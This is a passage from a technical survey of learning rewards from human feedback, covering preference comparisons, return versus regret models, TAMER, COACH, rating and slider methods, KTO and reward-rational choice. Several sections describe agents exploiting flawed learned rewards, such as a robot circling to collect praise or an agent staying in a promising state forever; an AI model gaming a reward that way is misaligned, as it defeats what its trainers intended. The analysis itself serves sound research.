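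With 700 comparisons per robot task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human choices ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. With 1,400 of the program's choices, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that learning was easier because the reward model rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human choices led to clearly better performance than the program's, apparently because people had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

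The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. Agents trained on the program's choices came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Beamrider and Pong, learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human choices usually did about as well as those trained on the program's, or slightly worse. On Qbert they never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, they did better than agents trained on the true reward. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns the game's reward, but people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

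Each result with human choices comes from a single run, while the other results average three or five runs. A researcher rather than a contractor made the choices for two of the robot tasks. Small differences between the results with human choices and those with the program's choices are therefore weak evidence.

Three further tasks had no reward function. Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and could judge success only by watching the results.

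Clip length also mattered. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand what they were seeing, but once clips were long enough, viewing time grew in proportion to their length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range.

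### Comparisons against exact scores

One experiment tested whether comparisons are a good training signal, apart from being easy for people to give. The reward model learned to predict the true total reward of each segment by minimising the squared error, instead of learning from choices. A program supplied both the totals and the choices, so neither contained human mistakes.

On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning to predict each segment's total reward. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varied widely. Suppose two segments have true totals of 100 and 50, and the model predicts 20 and 10. The squared errors are 6,400 and 1,600, so training makes large changes to predictions that already rank the two segments correctly. The Bradley-Terry loss for the same predictions is about 0.00005.

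Neither signal was consistently better on Atari. The researchers limited each reward to between −1 and 1, so the model had to predict little more than whether a reward was positive or negative. They could not do the same for the robots, where the relative size of the rewards matters.

An exact total contains more information than a choice, since two totals show which is higher. So the scores must have failed on the robot tasks because they were hard to fit, and a different scale or loss function might have helped. With human feedback, comparisons had another advantage. The researchers used them mainly because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially on the robot tasks.

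### Do people judge return or regret?

The Bradley-Terry formula above assumes that people judge only the rewards within each segment. In the 2017 study, contractors were told to do this: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a segment starts and where it leads.

One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return, because the scrape incurs a negative reward and the crash has not happened yet. Most people would probably still prefer the second.

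Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return the agent could expect from situation $s$ onwards. If chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_k$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \bigl[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_k)\bigr].$$

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and each step has a reward of −1, so $V^*(s_0) = -5$. A segment of two steps towards the goal has a return of −2 and leaves the agent three steps away, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. A segment of two steps in the wrong direction also has a return of −2 but leaves the agent seven steps away, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. If people judge by return, they should choose each segment half the time. If they judge by regret, the Bradley-Terry formula,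 with negative regret in place of return, gives a 98 percent chance that they prefer the segment towards the goal.

When chance affects the outcome, regret measures the quality of the decisions, not the luck. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and driving cost one or two dollars per square. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for the return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Very roughly, the regret model gave people's choices a probability of 57 percent and the return model 54 percent. The improvement is small, but the regret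 model also produced near-optimal policies more often when there were few preferences. Both models always produced them when there were enough.

The two models agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of a deterministic task. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories when it simulates human preferences, although this makes credit assignment harder. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the argument to language models, because people judging an unfinished response imagine how it will continue.

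### What happens if the assumption is wrong

The 2017 method works well, even though it should apparently learn the wrong thing if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The negative of a segment's regret is a sum over its steps, just like a return. Each step contributes its advantage, which is zero for the best available action and negative for any other. An algorithm that fits numbers whose sums explain people's choices will therefore learn advantages, and the programmer will use them as rewards.

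An agent that maximises exact advantages still learns the best policy, and learns it more easily, because each advantage already includes the action's effect on future rewards. The advantage is in effect the true reward plus a potential-based reward, with $V^*$ as the measure of how promising a situation is. But learned estimates of the advantages will contain errors. If the estimates for a loop of actions mistakenly add up to a positive total, the agent can repeat the loop forever, like the boat in the lagoon.

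*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that the mistake can be much worse if the reward model scores situations instead of actions. The paper assumes that people judge a segment by its return plus the value of the situation where it ends. If people compare single steps from the same starting point, the fitted reward for each situation is its value plus a constant. The agent then earns reward for as long as it stays in a promising situation, not only for reaching one.

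Their example has three states: waiting, with reward 0; preparation, with reward −1; and a goal, with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to waiting. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and waiting takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle then earns 19 in about 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. If the reward model gives preparation a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal, the predicted reward is 1 per step for staying there and only 0.21 per step for the cycle. The agent therefore stays in preparation forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

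The regret model's own weakness is that it assumes people know the best course of action. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must reach a treasure in a grid. A person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, closer to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. An algorithm that has the true layout and assumes the person knows it would infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

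Marklund and Van Roy learn two functions from the choices, one for reward and one for how the person expects things to continue from each situation. The second function then captures the mistaken belief, and the reward stays correct. In *SP3O*, which trains the policy without a reward model, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) instead assume that people estimate how well the policy they are watching will do next. This requires less knowledge than estimating regret, because people don't have to know the best policy.

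### Getting people to fit the model

Researchers can also change how people answer so that the answers fit the model the algorithm assumes. The 2017 instruction to judge only what happens in the clip was a simple attempt at this. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

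They first showed people the return or regret of each segment next to the clips. This is possible only in an experiment, because calculating either number requires the reward function, which is missing in practice. Next, they taught people to work out either return or regret themselves and gave them feedback on practice comparisons. In one version, they then moved people to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. Finally, they changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret.

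The table shows the percentage of choices that agreed with the intended model, without and with each intervention.

| Intervention | Aimed at return | Aimed at regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Without any intervention, people's choices agreed with regret more often than with return in all four experiments, which supports the earlier findings of Knox and colleagues. This left less room for improvement when the aim was to make choices agree with regret. Training for regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that working out regret and learning a second game was too tiring, and people in that group did find it harder to concentrate. That group still agreed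 with the regret rule more than the other group agreed with the return rule.

Better agreement usually led to better reward functions, but training people to judge by return in the original game was an exception. The reward functions learned from their choices often produced poor policies, at least partly because of the arbitrary zero point. The algorithm can determine the zero point only from pairs of segments with different lengths, where one reaches the end of the task early and the other keeps going. The randomly generated segments included too few of these pairs. Adding 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early, with a program making the choices, produced near-optimal policies more often.

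Except in the experiment that displayed the numbers, each group had only nine or ten people. Many others failed a test of whether they understood the game, including 33 of the 60 people in the experiment with different questions. The participants had also learned the reward function beforehand, while people giving feedback on a real task would rely on their own sense of what is good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect little benefit for most current language model training, which treats a whole answer as a single decision, but more for tasks that take many steps.

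## Learning from scalar rewards given by people

When a trainer watching an agent presses the key for +1, she may mean that the agent should collect as much of this reward as possible, that the action was right given its likely consequences, or that the agent did better than usual. Each meaning calls for a different update rule, and an algorithm built for one can fail badly when the trainer means another.

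### Treating approval as reward

The simplest approach is to feed the person's numbers to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate $Q(o,a)$ of the discounted return that follows from taking action $a$ after observation $o$. When the person gives the number $h$ and the agent sees the next observation $o'$, the update is

$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\bigl[h + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\bigr],$$

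where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The agent thus values an action for the praise it brings now and for all the praise it makes possible later.

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to come to her across a tiled floor. She gives +1 for every step that brings it closer and nothing for other steps, and the attempt ends when it arrives. From ten steps away, walking straight to her earns 10. But the robot could also circle a square of four tiles. Two steps of each lap bring it closer, so six laps earn 12, and it can keep going. With $\gamma = 0.99$, circling forever is worth about 50. Even a robot right next to the trainer would earn only 1 for the last step, so it circles instead.

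In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) call this the "positive circuits" problem. The trainer could prevent it by giving −1 for every step away, because each lap would then sum to zero, as with a potential-based reward. People rarely keep such a balance. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of them were teaching Tetris agents that cleared fewer than ten lines a game.

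To test how this affects learning, Knox and Stone used an algorithm to maximise the feedback predicted by models of 19 people's feedback on Mountain Car, the task of driving an underpowered car up a hill. They varied the discount factor. Performance was the worst possible for all 19 models with $\gamma = 1$ and for 18 of them with $\gamma = 0.99$, because cars that never reached the top received more predicted praise than cars that did.

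Those 19 people had been teaching an agent that looked only at immediate feedback, and they might have behaved differently with another kind of agent. So in a second experiment, 42 people, after exclusions, taught a robot to navigate a small maze while it was already learning with one of five discount factors. Agents again did worse as $\gamma$ rose, and about 87 percent of trainers created at least one loop with a positive total. Trainers did adapt somewhat. Everyone teaching a robot with $\gamma = 0$ gave mostly reward, while most of those teaching one with $\gamma$ of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly punishment.

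One remedy is to discount future rewards heavily. With $\gamma = 0.5$, circling next to the trainer is worth only 0.4, so the robot takes the last step. Knox and Stone noticed that nearly all earlier researchers had used unusually low discount factors with human feedback, a pattern nobody had pointed out before.

The other remedy is to keep the task from ending. If the robot returns to its starting point when it reaches the trainer and continues to earn reward, walking straight to her earns 1 per step and circling earns 0.5. In the maze, the agent learned well with this change for every discount factor below 1. The change helped less when the agent mostly updated its estimates for situations near its current one, as many algorithms do in larger tasks.

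### Predicting approval: TAMER

Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the future from the update altogether, which gives Knox and Stone's 2009 method, TAMER. After each piece of feedback, the agent corrects its prediction $\hat H(o,a)$ of the trainer's number:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\bigl[h - \hat H_\theta(o,a)\bigr]\nabla_\theta \hat H_\theta(o,a).$$

It then takes the action with the highest $\hat H$. The robot on the tiled floor learns that steps towards the trainer earn 1 and other steps earn 0, so it walks straight to her.

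This works because the trainer has already considered an action's long-term consequences when she judges it, like a chess player who marks a blunder at once. The agent therefore only has to assign credit to its actions from the last second or so. The drawback is that she has to judge how the agent acts step by step, and can't simply reward it for reaching the goal and let it work out the route.

That last second still matters because people need time to react. In Knox and Stone's version of Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. They assumed that feedback referred to events 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier and divided the credit among the two or three actions in that window. Tetris was easier because the agent placed less than one piece per second, so people could judge each placement.

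In experiments on Tetris and Mountain Car, TAMER's advantage was that its agents learned faster early on. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best comparable method that learned without a trainer cleared 5 lines at that point and 50 after 120 games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 500 games. On Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people did better than a standard learning algorithm for about the first five attempts, after which a well-tuned version of that algorithm caught up.

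### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER used a linear model, which is too simple for learning from raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the linear model with a neural network and had people teach it to play Atari Bowling. In the game, the player positions a character, releases the ball, and can make the ball curve once on its way to the pins.

The network's input was the two latest screens, or 51,200 numbers. Fifteen minutes of feedback could not train a network that large from scratch. Warnell and colleagues therefore first trained part of it without human feedback. This part learned to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers, from which a second network could reconstruct them. Human feedback then only had to train a small network on top, with two layers of 16 units. The system also stored all feedback and reused it. People pressed a key about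 once every 25 time steps, but the network made an extra update from stored feedback every 10 steps.

The loss for each pair of an action and a piece of feedback was

$$w\,\bigl[\hat H(o,a) - h\bigr]^2,$$

where the weight $w$ is the estimated probability that the person was responding to that action. Trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw. A weighting that spread credit evenly over roughly the last four seconds worked better than one that favoured the most recent moments.

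Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes and an expert player by the end. Six of the nine people trained an agent that beat their own score. Agents using the original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time. Two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms also failed, even with the 50 to 100 million training steps they normally get.

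Bowling suits this method unusually well. The outcome of each throw appears within seconds, and a trainer can judge it by counting pins, so her immediate approval closely reflects the action's long-run value. In a game where a good move helps only much later, she would have to recognise that it was good before seeing its result. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game. Two games of bowling are also only a rough measure of how well a person plays.

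### Judging against current behaviour: COACH

TAMER assumes that a trainer gives the same action in the same situation roughly the same number throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing a green area. They had programmed its behaviour in advance. In its first two attempts, the dog walked through the green area, took a safe detour, or took the shortest safe route, depending on the group. In the third attempt, every dog took the detour.

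People rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. For the first step of that third attempt, the average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the green area, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the shortest route. So people rated the same step positively when it was an improvement and negatively otherwise. The researchers had told people beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have strengthened the effect.

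MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a person's number resembles an advantage measured against the agent's current policy $\pi$:

$$A^\pi(o,a) = Q^\pi(o,a) - V^\pi(o).$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its current policy, and $V^\pi$ is the expected return if it follows that policy from the start. These advantages can be positive, unlike those in the previous section, which compared an action with the best available one.

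Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +5. Once the agent nearly always takes the best, the middle action's advantage is about −5 and the best action's is close to 0. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will praise the middle action at first, punish it later, and stop praising the best action once it becomes routine.

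Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the number to change the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, h\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o).$$

Under COACH, a positive number makes the action more likely, a negative number makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its probability unchanged. TAMER can respond differently when the trainer's praise fades. If a TAMER agent predicts a reward of 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward, a +1 for staying still lowers the prediction of 5, and enough such updates will bring it below 3. Under COACH, the same +1 makes staying still more likely.

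MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects appeared, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, including following a ball and going back and forth between two objects. With TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for, so the comparison is little evidence of how the methods would perform with untrained users.

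If the trainer's numbers equal the advantage exactly, COACH converges to a policy that small changes cannot improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) extends this guarantee to a version in which each number also changes the probabilities of earlier actions. Feedback on later actions adds noise to these updates but does not favour any earlier action, because the advantages of later actions average to zero under the current policy.

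Real trainers only approximate advantages, because they have to guess the agent's policy from watching it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) simplifies their task by restricting feedback to −1, 0 or 1, which indicates only the direction in which to change the policy. If a trainer praises a mediocre action whenever she sees it, a COACH agent may still settle into that action before trying a better one often enough.

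### Feedback compared with demonstration

In a 2011 study, Knox and colleagues compared a TAMER-style method with demonstration on Mountain Car and on Cart Pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Both methods generalised by looking up the most similar recorded situations.

Demonstration worked better than feedback on both tasks, but the result depended heavily on the set-up. When students had already practised the task with the other method, feedback and demonstration worked almost equally well. The order was random, and 14 of the 16 students happened to start Cart Pole with feedback, which put feedback at a disadvantage. After 11 students had finished, the researchers began telling people to give feedback more often. Both methods then worked better, and the researchers could not explain why demonstration had improved.

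Knox and colleagues suspect that feedback requires more preparation than demonstration. Controlling a car with keys is familiar from video games, and a person learns how the task works by doing it. Rewarding and punishing an agent is unfamiliar, and a trainer who has never seen the task done well may not know what to reward. In an earlier Mountain Car study where trainers had more preparation, feedback came much closer to demonstration.

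Feedback did have the advantage that trainers watched the policy the agent had actually learned. The final policies performed at least as well as the agents had during teaching. With demonstration, the learned policy performed at best as well as the student who gave the demonstrations, and often worse. The student had no chance to notice this.

### Rating whole segments

People can also rate recorded segments, say from 1 to 5, to train a reward model. The policy then maximises the sum of predicted rewards, so each rating must describe the whole segment's return rather than the worth of a single action.

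The most direct method is regression. It fits the segment's predicted return $\hat R(\sigma)$ to the rating $c$ by minimising

$$\sum_{(\sigma, c)} \bigl(\hat R(\sigma) - c\bigr)^2.$$

Treating a person's ratings as scalar rewards assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. A person may well use 1 for anything from a slight stumble to a complete collapse. Even exact reward totals computed by a program were hard to fit on Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks.

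A second option is to treat the ratings as ordered classes, such as "bad", "okay" and "good", without deciding in advance how many points each is worth. White and colleagues did this in 2024 in a method they called rating-based reinforcement learning. They scaled predicted returns to lie between 0 and 1 and divided that range with boundaries $B_0, B_1, \ldots, B_n$. The predicted probability that a person puts a segment with scaled return $\hat G$ in class $i$ is

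$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-\kappa(\hat G - B_i)(\hat G - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-\kappa(\hat G - B_j)(\hat G - B_{j+1})}},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how sharply the classes are separated. The product in the exponent is negative only if $\hat G$ lies between the two boundaries of the class, which makes that class the most likely. With three equal classes and $\kappa = 10$, a segment with $\hat G = 0.5$ has a 60 percent chance of being "okay" and a 20 percent chance of each alternative.

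*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, from January 2026, criticises this loss because it is lowest when all segments with the same rating have the same predicted return. Two "good" segments may differ a great deal, so the loss can penalise the person's true reward function. The paper's own method, R4, uses only the order of the ratings. At each training step it draws one trajectory from each of the $n$ rating classes, ranks these trajectories by predicted return from 0 to $n-1$, and compares the ranks with the ratings:

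$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bigl(\text{rank}(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\bigr)^2.$$

If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$. Ordinary ranks jump when two trajectories change places, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 therefore uses smoothed ranks that change gradually with the predicted returns.

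When ratings contain no mistakes, the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that put every higher-rated trajectory above every lower-rated one. With random mistakes, the method still learns the right order if better trajectories get higher ratings on average. R4 therefore treats ratings much like comparisons. One trajectory from each of five rating classes gives ten ordered pairs at once, but the loss ignores how large the differences between ratings are.

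When a program supplied the ratings, R4 learned faster or reached a higher final return than White and colleagues' method on all three tasks with a fixed set of trajectories. The comparison on six other tasks, with feedback collected during training, also included three preference-based methods. R4 learned significantly faster than all four alternatives on three of these tasks and reached a higher final return on four. A rated trajectory and a compared pair each counted as one piece of feedback. R4 also used its own schedule for requesting ratings and its own way of choosing segments, but removing either made little difference.

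Eight people then rated recordings of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged hopping robot, or both. From 100 ratings per person, R4 achieved an average hidden return of −28 on the arm task, where zero is best, compared with −45 for White and colleagues' method. On the hopping task, the figures were 1,410 and 724. People gave no preferences in this study, so it doesn't show whether human ratings work better than human comparisons.

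### Scales that differ and drift

Participants in the R4 study could choose their own scale, and they used from 4 to 12 levels. They often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar hidden returns, and some used a level only once. Using a level only once is a problem for R4 because a trajectory that is alone in its class takes part in every training step, so one careless rating can have a large influence.

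The study trained a separate reward model for each person, which avoided the harder problem of combining people's ratings. If one person's 4 means "fairly good" and another's means "nearly perfect", pooling the ratings will mix up the order of the trajectories. A researcher could rescale each person's ratings to the same average, but this would be wrong if one person had seen better trajectories.

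The same person's rating scale can also change over time. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, and the virtual dog experiment later supported this. Suppose a person gives a robot's first successful hop a 4 out of 5. An hour later the robot usually hops three times before it falls, and she gives that a 3. Regression would teach the reward model that one hop is better than three. So would R4, since it assumes that a higher rating always means a better trajectory. Comparing the two clips side by side would avoid this problem, because she would judge both by the same standard.

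The participants could extend their scales by giving a lower rating, such as −1, to a clip worse than any they had already given the lowest rating. R4 can also add and merge classes during training. In the experiments with simulated ratings, it divided poor behaviour finely at first, then merged those classes as better trajectories appeared. This accommodates a scale that people extend or simplify, but it can't correct an old rating of 4 that the person would now make a 2. TAMER handles gradual drift more crudely, because each new reward partly overwrites the older ones. This can also erase what the agent had learned correctly, as happened with the wheeled robot.

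### Sliders and single labels

One way to keep a fixed point of reference without losing the size of a difference is to show two trajectories and ask how much better one is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, gave people a slider running from −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, to 1, a strong preference for the other. They assumed that a person moves it in proportion to the difference in return, up to a limit:

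$$\psi = \frac{R(P) - R(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}, \quad \text{cut off at } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two trajectories, $\delta$ is the largest difference between any two available trajectories, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how readily the person pushes the slider to the end. If $\delta = 10$, a difference of 2 puts the slider at 0.2 for someone with $\alpha = 1$ and at 0.4 for someone with $\alpha = 0.5$. The algorithm estimates $\alpha$ along with the reward function, so it can account for both cautious and emphatic people. It also assumes that people place the slider with some random error.

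In a driving simulation with 284 simulated users, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a choice between "first", "second" and "about equal". They measured how closely the learned reward function matched the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. After 20 well-chosen questions, the slider scored 0.86 and the choices 0.77.

They then asked people to teach a robot arm to serve a drink the way they liked, with ten questions per method. Reward functions learned from the slider predicted people's later answers significantly better. Those answers were also slider positions, which may have favoured the slider. When people watched the robot carry out what it had learned, they were about equally satisfied with both methods. The task had only 120 possible trajectories, so a rough idea of someone's taste may have been enough to find a good one.

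Other methods ask for less than a rating. Many language-model products let a user mark a single answer as good or bad, with no second answer to compare it with. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) in 2024 to train a model directly on such labels. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$\ell = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

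which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. KTO compares $\ell$ with a reference point $z$, roughly the average of $\ell$ over the model's own current answers. Leaving aside weights for how common each label is, training maximises $\sigma(c(\ell - z))$ for answers marked good and $\sigma(c(z - \ell))$ for answers marked bad. Here $c$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that the Bradley-Terry model also uses to turn a difference into a probability.

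The curve is steepest where $\ell$ equals $z$ and almost flat far from that point. Training therefore does little to raise the probability of a good answer that is already much more likely than before, or of one that is still extremely unlikely, which limits the damage from a wrong label. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat training on preferences in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

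Praise loops cannot arise here because each attempt ends after one answer and one label. Shifting standards are still a problem, since the reference point $z$ follows the model's behaviour, not the user's expectations. An answer that got a thumbs-up last year still counts as good after the user has come to expect more.

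## What each form of feedback can reveal about the goal

Demonstrations, preferences and scalar rewards are all evidence about the reward function a person has in mind. To compare how much evidence each provides, researchers need a model that covers all three.

### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Each option $c$ in the set $\mathcal{C}$ stands for a trajectory $\psi(c)$, and the person is more likely to choose an option the higher the return of its trajectory:

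$$P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}.$$

Here $R$ is the return and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. If $\beta$ is very large, the person almost always picks the best option, so each choice shows that the chosen trajectory has at least as high a return as every alternative.

The forms of feedback differ in what the person could have chosen instead.

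| Feedback | Options | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The trajectory itself |
| Reward or punishment | +1 and −1 | +1: what the robot did; −1: what the person expected it to do |

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model for a comparison and the maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning formula, with $\beta$ added, for a demonstration. The last row reflects the finding that people reward and punish relative to their expectations, as they did with the virtual dog.

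The designer knows for certain what the options were only when the feedback is a comparison. A demonstrator may be unable to perform some trajectories or may never have thought of them, and a trainer doesn't say what she expected. Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing the options wrongly can worsen the estimate of the reward function.

### What one piece of feedback rules out

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the model with a robot that crosses a grid with a rug in it. Its return depends on three unknown weights, for going on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal. A person compares two paths to the goal, one of which crosses the rug. If they prefer the path that avoids the rug, their choice rules out every reward function that favours going on the rug. It reveals nothing about the weight for reaching the goal, because both paths end there.

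A demonstration of walking around the rug to the goal rules out the same reward functions and more. The person could have stopped short of the goal, so reaching it can't be bad. She could also have walked over the edge of the rug, so getting the rug dirty can't be good.

A simplified version with two weights shows the arithmetic. Let each square of rug earn $w_{\text{rug}}$ and the goal earn $w_{\text{goal}}$. Walking around the rug earns $w_{\text{goal}}$, walking across three squares of it earns $w_{\text{goal}} + 3w_{\text{rug}}$, and staying put earns 0. If a person prefers walking around to walking across, then

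$$w_{\text{goal}} \ge w_{\text{goal}} + 3w_{\text{rug}}, \quad\text{so}\quad w_{\text{rug}} \le 0.$$

The goal's weight cancels out. If each weight was equally likely to be positive or negative, half of the possibilities remain. A demonstration of walking around must also score at least as well as staying put, which adds $w_{\text{goal}} \ge 0$ and leaves a quarter of the possibilities.

The meaning of a punishment depends on what the trainer expected the robot to do. Suppose the robot walks across the rug and she gives −1. If she expected it to walk around, the punishment again means $w_{\text{rug}} \le 0$. If she expected it to stay put, the punishment means $w_{\text{goal}} + 3w_{\text{rug}} \le 0$, so reaching the goal by crossing the rug is no better than staying put.

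### Why the ranking reverses with unlimited feedback

One demonstration rules out more reward functions than one comparison. However, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that all possible comparisons together rule out more than all possible demonstrations.

Their proof assumes that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the robot is on the rug. The return of a trajectory is then $w^\top \Phi(\tau)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $\Phi(\tau)$ adds up the discounted features along the way. They also assume a teacher who never makes mistakes. Each judgement that $\tau^+$ is at least as good as $\tau^-$ then becomes an inequality,

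$$w^\top\bigl(\Phi(\tau^+) - \Phi(\tau^-)\bigr) \ge 0.$$

Let $H$ be the set of weights, with $\lVert w \rVert \le 1$, that satisfy every inequality a form of feedback can produce, and let $G(H)$ be its volume. The proposition is that

$$H_{\text{comparison}} \subsetneq H_{\text{demo}} \quad\text{and}\quad G(H_{\text{comparison}}) < G(H_{\text{demo}}).$$

A demonstration only shows that a best trajectory is at least as good as others from the same starting state. A person could convey the same information by comparing that trajectory with each of the others, so comparisons can rule out any reward weights that demonstrations can. She can also compare two trajectories when neither is the best, or when they start in different states. Larian and colleagues assume that some of these extra rankings do not already follow from the demonstrations, in which case comparisons leave a strictly smaller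 set of possible weights than demonstrations do.

In the rug example, a person could compare crossing the rug with staying put. If she prefers crossing, then $w_{\text{goal}} \ge -3w_{\text{rug}}$, so reaching the goal is worth damaging three squares of rug. A demonstration of walking around doesn't show this. The difference matters when something, such as a box, blocks the way around, because the robot must then either cross the rug or give up.

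Larian and colleagues also simulated limited feedback in a small grid with two features. A single demonstration left a narrow range of possible weights, and further demonstrations changed it little. With comparisons, the range started wide and took 15 to 20 queries to become about as narrow. *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, an earlier paper by Larian, Belsare and colleagues, measured how far the agent might still be from the best policy. A cautious estimate of this gap fell almost to zero after four demonstrations, but levelled off above zero with up to 40 comparisons. These simulations count pieces of feedback and don't measure how long a person would take to give them.

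Even every possible comparison from a single environment may not reveal the whole goal. In a room without a rug, for example, no form of feedback can show what a robot should do about rugs. Larian and colleagues proved a general version of this and wrote an algorithm that first picks environments exposing different features, then picks the feedback to give in each. Agents taught this way made almost no serious mistakes in layouts they had never seen, while agents given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse. The algorithm has to know the true weights, so this result describes what an ideal teacher could achieve.

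### Where each form leaves uncertainty

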